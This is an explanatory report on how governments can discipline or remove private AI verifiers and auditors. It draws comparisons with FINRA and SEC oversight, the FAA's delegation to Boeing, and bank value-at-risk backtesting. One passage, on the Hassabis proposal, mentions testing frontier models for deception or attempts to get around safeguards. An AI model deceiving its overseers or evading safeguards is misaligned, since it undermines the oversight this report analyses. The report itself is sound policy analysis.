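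### The auditor register

AB 1405 applies more broadly, to anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. An auditor might check whether a developer has followed its safety framework, as SB 53 requires. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of these auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

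The register therefore gives the state a stronger sanction than SB 813 does. An auditor that loses its registration must stop selling compliance audits, while a verifier that loses its SB 813 designation may still sell them if it remains on the register. Neither law provides that removal from the register also ends a designation, so the agency may have to run two procedures against the same company.

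Removal starts with a complaint, which members of the public can submit through the agency's website. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. It may remove an auditor for any violation of the law and may refer the violation to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fines, so the attorney general would presumably have to seek a penalty under other laws.

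The agency must first send the auditor written notice of its reasons and allow a reasonable opportunity to cure the violation or contest the removal. For example, the law bars auditors from staffing an audit with anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An auditor that broke this rule might cure the violation by repeating the work with different staff. It's harder to see how an auditor could cure a deliberately false report. SB 813 doesn't guarantee designated verifiers any such notice or cure period, though the agency could include them in its procedures.

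Accounting firms go through a separate process. If the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the firm and the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board investigates under its existing powers and reports its findings and any action to the agency. This spares firms two parallel investigations, but gives the main one to a body that specialises in accounting. The text does not say clearly whether the agency could still remove the firm from its own register if the board took no action.

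The power to remove auditors is a late addition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill with a list of auditors and a system for reporting misconduct, but no stated power to remove anyone. That version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor can therefore join the developer the day after signing a favourable report, and the agency would have no violation to act on unless it could show that the two had discussed the job earlier or that the auditor's judgement was not impartial.

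Enforcement will also cost money. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover the reasonable costs of the final scheme, but the legislature must approve the spending. If 20 auditors split the earlier estimate equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and the agency would lose 5% of that income whenever it removed one.

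### What the developer loses

These laws provide for disciplining verifiers and auditors but do not affect the developer's own authority. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before developing or releasing a model. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, how a developer could fix the faults they find, but neither law requires the developer to follow that advice.

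In 2029, a developer might hire a designated verifier to check whether its test environments are as secure as it promised in its framework. If the verifier reports that they are without examining them, and an employee of the verifier tells the agency, the agency can investigate, give notice, remove the verifier from the register and terminate its designation. The developer may then hire another verifier or go without one, and its chief executive can release the next model the same day. If the test environments do fall short of the framework, the attorney general can sue the developer under SB 53, but that power existed before either law.

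Under Hadfield and Clark's model, a developer whose regulator lost its licence would have to find another licensed one. California has adopted their idea of private assessors, but it doesn't require developers to use one or set the results that assessors must achieve. The March 2025 bill also left certification voluntary, but a developer that lost its certification would have lost a near-complete defence against injury claims. Legislators later removed that defence, which preserved injured people's right to sue but also removed most of what a developer stood to lose if its verifier was disqualified.

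Developers still have a small legal incentive to get audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The Business Software Alliance fears that developers will feel obliged to buy audits in case they are sued. If the verifier had since been disqualified, the other side's lawyers would surely mention it, which would embarrass the developer. But the audit would not automatically become irrelevant when the verifier lost its designation, because the clause refers to the standard the audit followed.

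Disqualifying a verifier would have greater consequences under the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed verifier to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety frameworks. A federal centre could suspend or revoke the verifier's licence, and the developer would then need a new verifier to comply with the law. The centre could refer a developer's own violations to the attorney general, but its power to suspend and revoke licences would apply only to verifiers.

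## Who could discipline or close an industry-run regulator for frontier AI?

As far as anyone has reported, no public body could discipline or close the private regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. They are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is also funded by its industry. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can rewrite FINRA's rules, remove its directors and end its registration.

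### The Hassabis proposal

Mark Thomas called for a FINRA-style regulator for AI in April 2026, and Google published its own proposal in June, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, backed the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling on the United States to establish a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral.

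Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test each model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the funding, because good researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger grew.

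An industry-run regulator would have a good deal of discretion. For example, it would choose the benchmarks that define a "frontier-class" model, and so decide which companies it regulates. FINRA cannot do this, because Congress and the SEC define who counts as a broker.

Hassabis describes the body as "federally overseen" but doesn't say which agency would oversee it or what that agency could do. He wants it to answer to the US government and have a majority-independent board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In his essay, he promises only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Independent members can restrain the companies if the companies don't appoint them and can't dismiss them, but neither Hassabis nor Axios explains how appointments would work.

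The White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article, two of whose three authors had been chief AI officials at federal agencies, says that a body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable. But it points out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. The SEC's staff know about securities, but to supervise this body they would also need clearance to read a report on biological weapons and enough expertise to notice if the tests behind it were poor.

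### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September, the plan no longer included federal oversight. The three companies had wanted it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

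The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would also run tests, which might duplicate the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models.

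The group had discussed well-known people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. It also had not decided who could join. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. Mondaq notes that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards. However, none of the three is among the Authority's founders.

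No charter appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the Authority does not appear to have opened. The reports don't explain what the Authority could do to a member that ignored it or mention anyone who could overrule it.

The founders would have the most power over the Authority. If they supply most of its money, they could discipline it by withholding funds, and any of them could presumably leave. Unfortunately, a developer is most likely to want to leave just after the Authority has found fault with its model.

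Antitrust law provides some outside control. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* that the exchange had broken antitrust law by cutting off two Texas dealers' telephone connections to its members without a hearing. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after its officials, one of whom worked for a manufacturer of boiler parts, used its safety code to suggest that a competitor's product was unsafe. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

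A court could therefore punish the Authority for using safety standards to keep Cohere out of the market. But antitrust law mostly protects competition, so it would be of little use against an Authority that was equally lenient with everyone. If the Authority certified an auditor that approved every model, competitors would have little to complain about. The FTC would also find it hard to bring a deception case if the Authority was open about its low standards.

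### FINRA and Section 19

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Its authority depends on its registration with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The act also requires most brokers that deal with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.

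FINRA can expel a broker for offenses such as stealing from customers. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal court. An expelled broker usually loses its business, but FINRA keeps all of its authority over everyone else.

The SEC's powers over FINRA itself come from Section 19 of the act, which applies to self-regulatory organizations in general, including stock exchanges. The table shows how the SEC's main powers apply to FINRA.

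| What the SEC can do | What it must find | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Add to, delete or change FINRA's rules | The change is necessary or appropriate to ensure fair administration, bring the rules into line with the act, or further the act's purposes | Public notice, with an opportunity to comment in writing and in person |
| Censure FINRA, limit its functions, suspend its registration for up to 12 months, or revoke it | FINRA has violated, or is unable to comply with, the act, the SEC's rules or its own rules; or it has failed, "without reasonable justification or excuse", to make its members comply | Findings on the record, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing |
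| Remove or censure an officer or director | The person wilfully violated the law or FINRA's rules, wilfully abused their authority, or failed without reasonable justification or excuse to enforce compliance | The same |

For everything in the last two rows, the SEC must also conclude that the sanction is necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors, or to further the act's other purposes. FINRA can challenge a final order in a federal appeals court.

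The same findings that let the SEC censure FINRA also let it revoke FINRA's registration, and the SEC decides which sanction fits. The SEC can also act without proving fault, because the law covers an organization that is "unable to comply". An organization that had run out of money for inspectors could lose its registration even if everyone there had behaved honourably. California's new law on AI verifiers doesn't list a comparable ground.

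Suppose a federal agency had the same powers over the Standards Authority, and the Authority knowingly let a member release a model without half of the required biological tests. The agency could censure the Authority, stop it from handling biological risk, or suspend it altogether while someone else did its work. It could also remove the director who approved the release. But if the Authority's rules had never required those tests, the Authority might have enforced its rules perfectly. The agency would need the power in the first row, which lets it change the rules without accusing anyone of misconduct.

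The Cato Institute (2026) describes a "federalization of self-regulation", in which the SEC increasingly sets the rules and reviews the decisions of the private bodies it oversees. Cato, which is generally wary of regulation, considers some of this justified because these bodies can fine firms and exclude them from the market. The same would be true of an AI body once developers needed its approval to release a model.

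### The 1996 action against the NASD

The SEC's best-known action of this kind concerned FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated its dealers. American stock prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

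By avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, dealers kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when competition might have brought it down to 12.5 cents. On 1,000 shares, the extra eighth was worth $125 to the dealers. After newspapers reported a study of the practice, dealers in several of the largest stocks abruptly started to use odd eighths.

After an investigation, the SEC issued an order under Section 19 in August 1996. It found that the NASD had known about the pricing convention since 1990 and had not investigated it properly. The NASD had also failed to make dealers honour the prices they quoted and report their trades on time. The SEC found that dealers had too much influence over how the NASD regulated them, and that the NASD had been quicker to pursue the small firms whose trading annoyed those dealers.

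These findings would have allowed the SEC to revoke the NASD's registration. Instead it censured the NASD, which accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to reforms. The NASD had to

- fill at least half of the seats on its board with people from outside the industry
- give its professional staff independence in disciplinary cases
- spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement
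- hire an outside consultant to review its progress

The NASD had already begun to separate its regulatory work from the Nasdaq market after a committee it had appointed recommended the change.

Revocation would have been difficult because the NASD regulated more than 5,000 firms and no other association was ready to take them. From 1965 to 1983, brokers could stay out of the NASD if they submitted to direct regulation by the SEC, but Congress then abolished that programme and made membership compulsory. To replace the NASD in 1996, the SEC would have had to rebuild the programme quickly.

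The SEC has closed a smaller organization, the San Francisco Mining Exchange, a market for speculative mining shares that probably few investors depended on. In the 1960s the SEC withdrew the exchange's registration for violating the Securities Exchange Act and failing to enforce it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1967, and the exchange shut.

Larger organizations have kept their registration. The SEC censured the New York Stock Exchange in 2005 for failing to stop traders on its floor from putting their own trades ahead of customers' orders. In 2011 it ordered FINRA to hire an independent consultant after a regional director altered records hours before giving them to SEC inspectors. This was the third time in eight years that employees of FINRA or the NASD had given the SEC altered or misleading documents. In 2013 the Chicago Board Options Exchange agreed to pay a $6 million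 penalty for failures in its oversight of traders.

An AI regulator with only a few members should in theory be easier to replace than the NASD, but closing it might suit its members. If the Standards Authority closed, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each go back to judging their own models, whereas brokers still have to obey federal securities law if their association closes.

### Steele's objection and a reply

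Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the lessons of financial regulation in his Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). He accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be one part of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He fears that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few large companies and their investors at the public's expense.

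*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article in favour of a supervised industry-run regulator, concedes that industry might capture it but argues that every form of regulation has this problem, including the present one. Technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A supervised body would bring some of that influence into a formal public process in which the government and outsiders also take part. It could also pay market wages, which government offices can't.

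This is a good argument for a self-regulator that is supervised, as FINRA is by the SEC, but a much weaker one for the Standards Authority, which so far has no supervisor and no public process. A company that gave up private lobbying for a seat on an unsupervised board would be unlikely to lose influence.

The NASD case supports both sides. The dealers captured their regulator even though the SEC had been supervising it for decades, as Steele's argument would suggest. Once the SEC had the evidence, however, it could force reforms that the NASD's members might never have voted for. But it took two academics to draw attention to the problem, which they could do because stock quotes were available to researchers. Academics could not easily do the same with a confidential test of an unreleased model, so an AI supervisor would need its own access to the test results.

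The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and keep industry money out of standard-setting altogether. Neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as a safe model, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. The Council compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that a board with a majority of public members can come to favour the industry again as those members acquire new conflicts of interest. The NASD's reforms alone would not have prevented that.

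Some conservatives object to FINRA for a different reason: they think private bodies are exercising powers that belong to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) describes an article from a year earlier that called for abolishing self-regulatory organizations as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Several American courts have taken a similar complaint seriously.

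### The constitutional limit on private regulators

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to a private body, under the private nondelegation doctrine. The Constitution gives federal power to officials whom voters can hold responsible, at least indirectly. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for competitors who had not agreed to them. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let industry boards propose minimum coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

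The commission was decisive because it had final authority. If a public agency can overrule a private body and chooses not to, the agency is responsible for the result, and voters can blame the government that runs it. A private body with final authority is accountable to its funders instead.

The horseracing cases show how much control a government agency needs over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, and it could not replace a lawful rule it thought unwise. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this arrangement unconstitutional. Within weeks Congress amended the law so that the FTC could change the Authority's rules, much as the SEC can change FINRA's.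 The Sixth Circuit then upheld the amended law.

The courts still disagreed about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new arrangement for rules but objected that the Authority could investigate people and bring cases without enough control from the FTC. It noted that the SEC, by contrast, can take away FINRA's enforcement powers. The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth, reasoning in part that the FTC could control enforcement by changing the rules for it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider them.

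The Supreme Court had just decided a related case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It upheld an arrangement in which a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate the charges that pay for telephone and internet subsidies, because the company only advises and the commission makes the decisions.

FINRA lost part of a case in November 2024. It had accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, of violating an earlier order to stop mistreating customers, and wanted to expel it through an expedited procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, so Alpine could have gone out of business before it had a chance to win an appeal. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, and that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had been able to review the decision. The court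 let FINRA's hearing go ahead and did not strike down FINRA as a whole. Alpine sought a broader ruling from the Supreme Court, which declined to hear its appeal in June 2025.

The power to discipline a private regulator also helps keep it lawful. An AI body that could block releases would be most likely to survive a court challenge if an agency could change its rules, review its decisions and take back its enforcement powers. The Standards Authority would probably not face this legal problem while membership is voluntary, because its members would have agreed to its rules and it would exercise no government power. The problem would arise if Congress required the Authority's approval before release.

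Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI could survive a constitutional challenge. The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), points to much the same lack of government expertise that led Hadfield and Clark to propose private regulators. That lack also makes a private body hard to supervise. An agency's authority to overrule a test result might satisfy the courts even if nobody at the agency could tell that the result was wrong.

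Agencies also have less legal power than they used to. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, notes that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules and statutory interpretations, and have strengthened companies' procedural protections in enforcement cases. It concludes that self-regulation will become one of the main ways of governing AI in the United States in the near term. But the private nondelegation cases require a strong agency to oversee any private body with compulsory powers, so the same courts may limit self-regulation.

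The Alpine ruling would be a problem for an AI regulator that has to act quickly. Some customers may lose money if a broker keeps trading while the SEC reviews its expulsion, but if a developer publicly releases a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while an agency reviews the decision to block it, nobody can get them back. A court might accept a short hold on one model more readily than the expulsion of a whole firm, but no court has decided this. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring the agency to issue the refusal itself, on the private body's advice, before the 30-day review ends.

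## How do aviation and bank regulators take back powers delegated to one firm?

Aviation regulators use their judgement to decide when to take back delegated powers, while bank regulators rely partly on a numerical test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can end a manufacturer's authority to certify its own aircraft at any time and for any reason. It took back only Boeing's authority to do the final check on two types of aircraft, and returned it in stages in 2025 and 2026. Bank regulators let large banks measure their own trading risk and count the days on which losses exceed the bank's forecast. If there are too many such days, the bank must hold more capital, and part of the bank may have to stop using its own model.

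### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

An airliner needs three main approvals in the United States. The FAA approves the design, then the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and finally each finished aircraft. The last approval, the airworthiness certificate, confirms that an aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Federal law lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

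Under that programme, known as ODA, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they sign certificates as the agency's representatives. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) reproduces the rules, which are in Part 183 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A unit may perform only the tasks listed in an FAA-approved manual. The manufacturer must give the unit enough authority to do its work and protect it from interference by the rest of the company.

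The FAA may inspect the manufacturer and its records "at any time and for any reason". The manufacturer must report within 48 hours any change that could affect its qualifications. If a change in staff or facilities might affect the unit's ability to do a task, the unit must stop doing that task until the FAA approves the change. This works like an automatic suspension limited to that task, and the FAA doesn't have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

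The rules let the FAA suspend or terminate the whole authorization "for any reason". They list four examples:

- the manufacturer has asked for it in writing
- the manufacturer has not properly performed its duties
- the manufacturer no longer meets the qualifications
- the authorization is no longer needed

The FAA can also add limits to an authorization or let it expire on its stated date, so it can use all four forms of withdrawal: suspension, narrowing, revocation and non-renewal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, must hold a hearing and make findings before it can suspend FINRA. The FAA has more freedom because the manufacturer is exercising the agency's own power. AI developers are not exercising power delegated by an agency.

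### The two withdrawals at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a sensor. AIN (2019), an aviation news service, reported that the FAA at first kept the authority to approve MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

On 26 November 2019, while the 737 MAX was still grounded, the FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for every new MAX, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The FAA said it would keep that authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes" (quoted in View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*).

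This did not address the main cause of the crashes, which was the aircraft's dangerous design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its design, so even a perfect inspector would have approved both aircraft. The FAA may well have had good reason to inspect each MAX before the fleet returned to service, but Boeing's unit kept its other work, including work on designs. Reforming how the FAA certifies new designs took an act of Congress in December 2020.

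An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it responded to the Hugging Face break-in by taking over only the final tests before release.

The FAA took back one task it had delegated to Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates for new 787s, after Boeing found structural flaws in finished aircraft. The Daily Times article *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight* reports that in January 2021 the FAA told Boeing it would issue the certificates for four specific 787s itself and could extend this to others. On 15 February 2022 it took over the certificates for all new 787s. Starting with four aircraft gave Boeing about a year's warning and required little extra work from the FAA.

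The Senate Commerce Committee said in a letter that the FAA had "revoked" the unit's ability to issue the certificates, but this only narrowed Boeing's overall authority, because the unit lost one task on two products.

### The FAA as a substitute inspector

FAA employees took over the inspections at the end of the production line from Boeing's unit, and had carried out more than 900 by August 2023. Taking over also let the FAA make Boeing book inspections in advance. Before that, Boeing could present an aircraft to its unit without notice, and the unit's members knew that their signature was the last step before delivery. FAA managers told the Inspector General that members were most likely to feel pressure from the company at that point.

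A public inspector can still miss a fault. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only the FAA could issue its certificate. Investigators published a photograph taken at Boeing's factory that showed the plug without bolts in three visible places. A final inspection may come too late to find this kind of fault because later work can hide it from view.

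The FAA then capped Boeing's production at 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Fidelity's *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*, and gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. The cap reduced how many aircraft Boeing could build but did not change who certified them.

### What the FAA watched

The FAA had plenty of information about Boeing but often couldn't use it. Its policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and the agency carried out more than 300. But final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787. Inspectors chose what to audit partly from their own experience, and usually visited during weekday first shifts. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency couldn't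 tell which processes it had already checked.

In the same three years, the FAA opened nearly 1,100 cases in which Boeing had failed to comply with its rules. Boeing had reported about 63% of these itself, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize violations that a company reports. The database didn't make it easy to see whether a fault had happened before, even though repeated faults are supposed to lead to stronger action. At least three times, the FAA accepted the same explanation for repeated faults at one supplier: the "institutionalized inertia" of an inherited way of working.

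In a November 2021 letter, the FAA complained that some engineers Boeing had appointed to the unit that acts for the agency lacked the necessary expertise, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification*. The Inspector General later reviewed 34 allegations that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the unit. The FAA had closed 14 of them, taking an average of 335 days each.

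The FAA can take back delegated powers for any reason, but it first has to notice a reason to do so. A regulator of AI developers might have the same difficulty. It could receive thousands of test results and incident reports and still not notice that the same kind of failure had occurred four times.

### How the authority returned

FAA officials first tried to give Boeing back the power to issue certificates in August 2023. The official who drafted the request had seen "a steady improvement" in Boeing's aircraft. The Inspector General's staff analysed that official's own figures and found that the 737 was getting worse. Its average number of faults per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three extra faults per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had completed only three inspections of the 787, too few to show a trend.

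The managers behind the request also didn't know that another part of the FAA had open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

The Inspector General asked for the criteria that Boeing had to meet to regain its authority. The FAA replied that they existed but couldn't produce them. In October 2024 the Inspector General recommended that the agency set "specific and measurable criteria", and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. As the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in its letter, that deadline was six months after the FAA was due to decide on the future of Boeing's wider authorization.

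The FAA renewed the wider authorization in May 2025, for three years from 1 June. One of its 2022 conditions was that members of the unit could act "without interference by company officials". Some in Congress thought Boeing should not get the inspections back yet. A senator quoted by Capitol Releases could not see how the company would gain credibility by inspecting its own aircraft while "the FAA's oversight is still broken".

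On 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, Boeing and the FAA found comparable levels of production quality. On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026). Boeing had lacked full authority over MAX certificates for more than six and a half years.

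The alternating weeks were a good idea because the figures would probably have revealed Boeing's leniency if its unit had been finding far fewer faults than the FAA. But similar figures don't prove that either inspector was finding everything, since both could have missed the same hidden bolts. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, which may have made them more careful than they will be in later years. The FAA's two announcements include neither the number of faults found nor a numerical standard for Boeing to meet.

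An AI regulator could not copy the alternating weeks exactly, because a developer releases only a few models a year and they differ from each other more than two aircraft of the same type do. The regulator could instead have the developer and an outside assessor judge the same model separately, and it could compare their findings before either saw the other's. This would cost more but might reveal more, since both would judge the same model.

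### Why the FAA did not revoke

The FAA probably took back so little because doing the work itself would have required too many extra staff and too much money. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do without delegation, AIN reported. These figures cover the whole programme, not just Boeing, but even a fraction of the staff and money would have been hard to find quickly. In the meantime, Boeing could not have obtained many routine approvals.

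The FAA could take over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing because it had people who could do that work, but it had no substitute for Boeing's whole unit. Aircraft leave the factory one at a time, and a small team of inspectors can check each against an already approved design. Approving a new flight-control system requires many more specialists.

Senator Richard Blumenthal thought the FAA should never have depended on Boeing to this extent. He said at the hearing that it had done "safety on the cheap" and had put the fox in charge of the henhouse. Elwell replied that delegation had existed for about 60 years and that the European regulator relied on it even more.

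*View from the Wing*, a travel blog, argues that FAA inspections added little, since the Alaska Airlines aircraft passed one. A single failure is weak evidence for this. FAA inspectors were finding more faults on each 737 by mid-2023 than in late 2020, and Boeing presumably fixed at least some of them before delivery. The blog is more persuasive when it says the government would need to build "a second Boeing" to repeat all the company's work.

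The FAA at least had employees who knew how to inspect an aircraft, because it had certified aircraft itself before delegating the work. Proposals for an aviation-style AI agency need to specify who would inspect AI systems on the first day after the agency withdraws a developer's delegated authority.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose a lot of money in a day. Regulators therefore require it to fund part of its business with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before they reach depositors. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for their trading, if their national supervisor approved. The committee's standards have no legal force until countries adopt them.

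A bank that uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold has a conflict of interest. If the model forecasts small losses, the bank needs less capital and can use the freed money to make more profit. A supervisor can examine the model's mathematics, but a large bank may hold millions of positions, and its staff will know them better than any outsider.

The forecast is usually a value-at-risk, or VaR, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how much the bank could lose on that day, which might be $11 million or $200 million.

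Supervisors check the model by backtesting it. Each day the bank compares its actual trading result with the VaR it had forecast, and a loss larger than the forecast counts as an exception. A sound model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones. The main part of the bank's capital for trading is set by multiplying its average ten-day VaR by a number that rises with the count of exceptions.

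| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose the bank's average ten-day VaR is $100 million. Under the 1996 rules it needs $300 million of capital in the green zone, $365 million after seven exceptions and $400 million in the red zone. The revised rules use lower multipliers because they multiply a harsher measure of loss, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, but they still count exceptions to VaR.

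In the yellow zone, the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that the model is basically sound and its results were bad luck, but the burden of proof is on the bank. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, raises the multiplier and investigates, and may also forbid the bank to use the model. American regulators can rescind their approval of a model, in whole or in part, if it no longer reflects the bank's risks accurately, regardless of the count.

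### The limits for trading desks

The revised Basel rules add a test for each trading desk, a group of traders who handle one kind of business, such as government bonds. A desk must stop using the bank's model if, within 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A sound model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and about 6 at the 97.5% level.

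The desk then has to calculate its capital with a standard formula that regulators wrote. The bank loses discretion over the calculation and usually has to hold more capital, which costs it money. The bank's other desks keep using the model. A desk can return to the model when its exceptions over the past 12 months are back within the limits and the model explains the desk's daily profits and losses well enough.

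Banks have to run the standard formula for all of their trading desks, including those that use the bank's own model. If a desk fails the test, its supervisor only has to switch to the standard figure it already has, whereas the FAA had to find inspectors for each 737.

The bank-wide zones have been law in the United States, the EU and Britain for many years. Several countries, including Japan, Canada and Switzerland, also apply the desk-level limits. The EU has postponed its version of the desk-level limits until January 2027, and Britain plans to introduce the rules on internal models in January 2028. US regulators proposed desk-level tests in 2023, but banks there are still under a 2013 rule that bases the multiplier on the whole bank's exceptions.

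### How often the count is wrong

A sound model will sometimes have a bad year, and a poor one will sometimes have a good year. If each day has the same chance *p* of an exception, and one day's result doesn't affect the next, the probability of at least *k* exceptions in 250 days is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{250} \binom{250}{i} p^i (1-p)^{250-i}$$

The table shows the results for a sound model, with an exception rate of 1%, and for two models that underestimate risk.

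| Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (1%) | Poor model (3%) | Very poor model (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more (yellow or red zone) | 10.8% | 87.2% | 99.5% |
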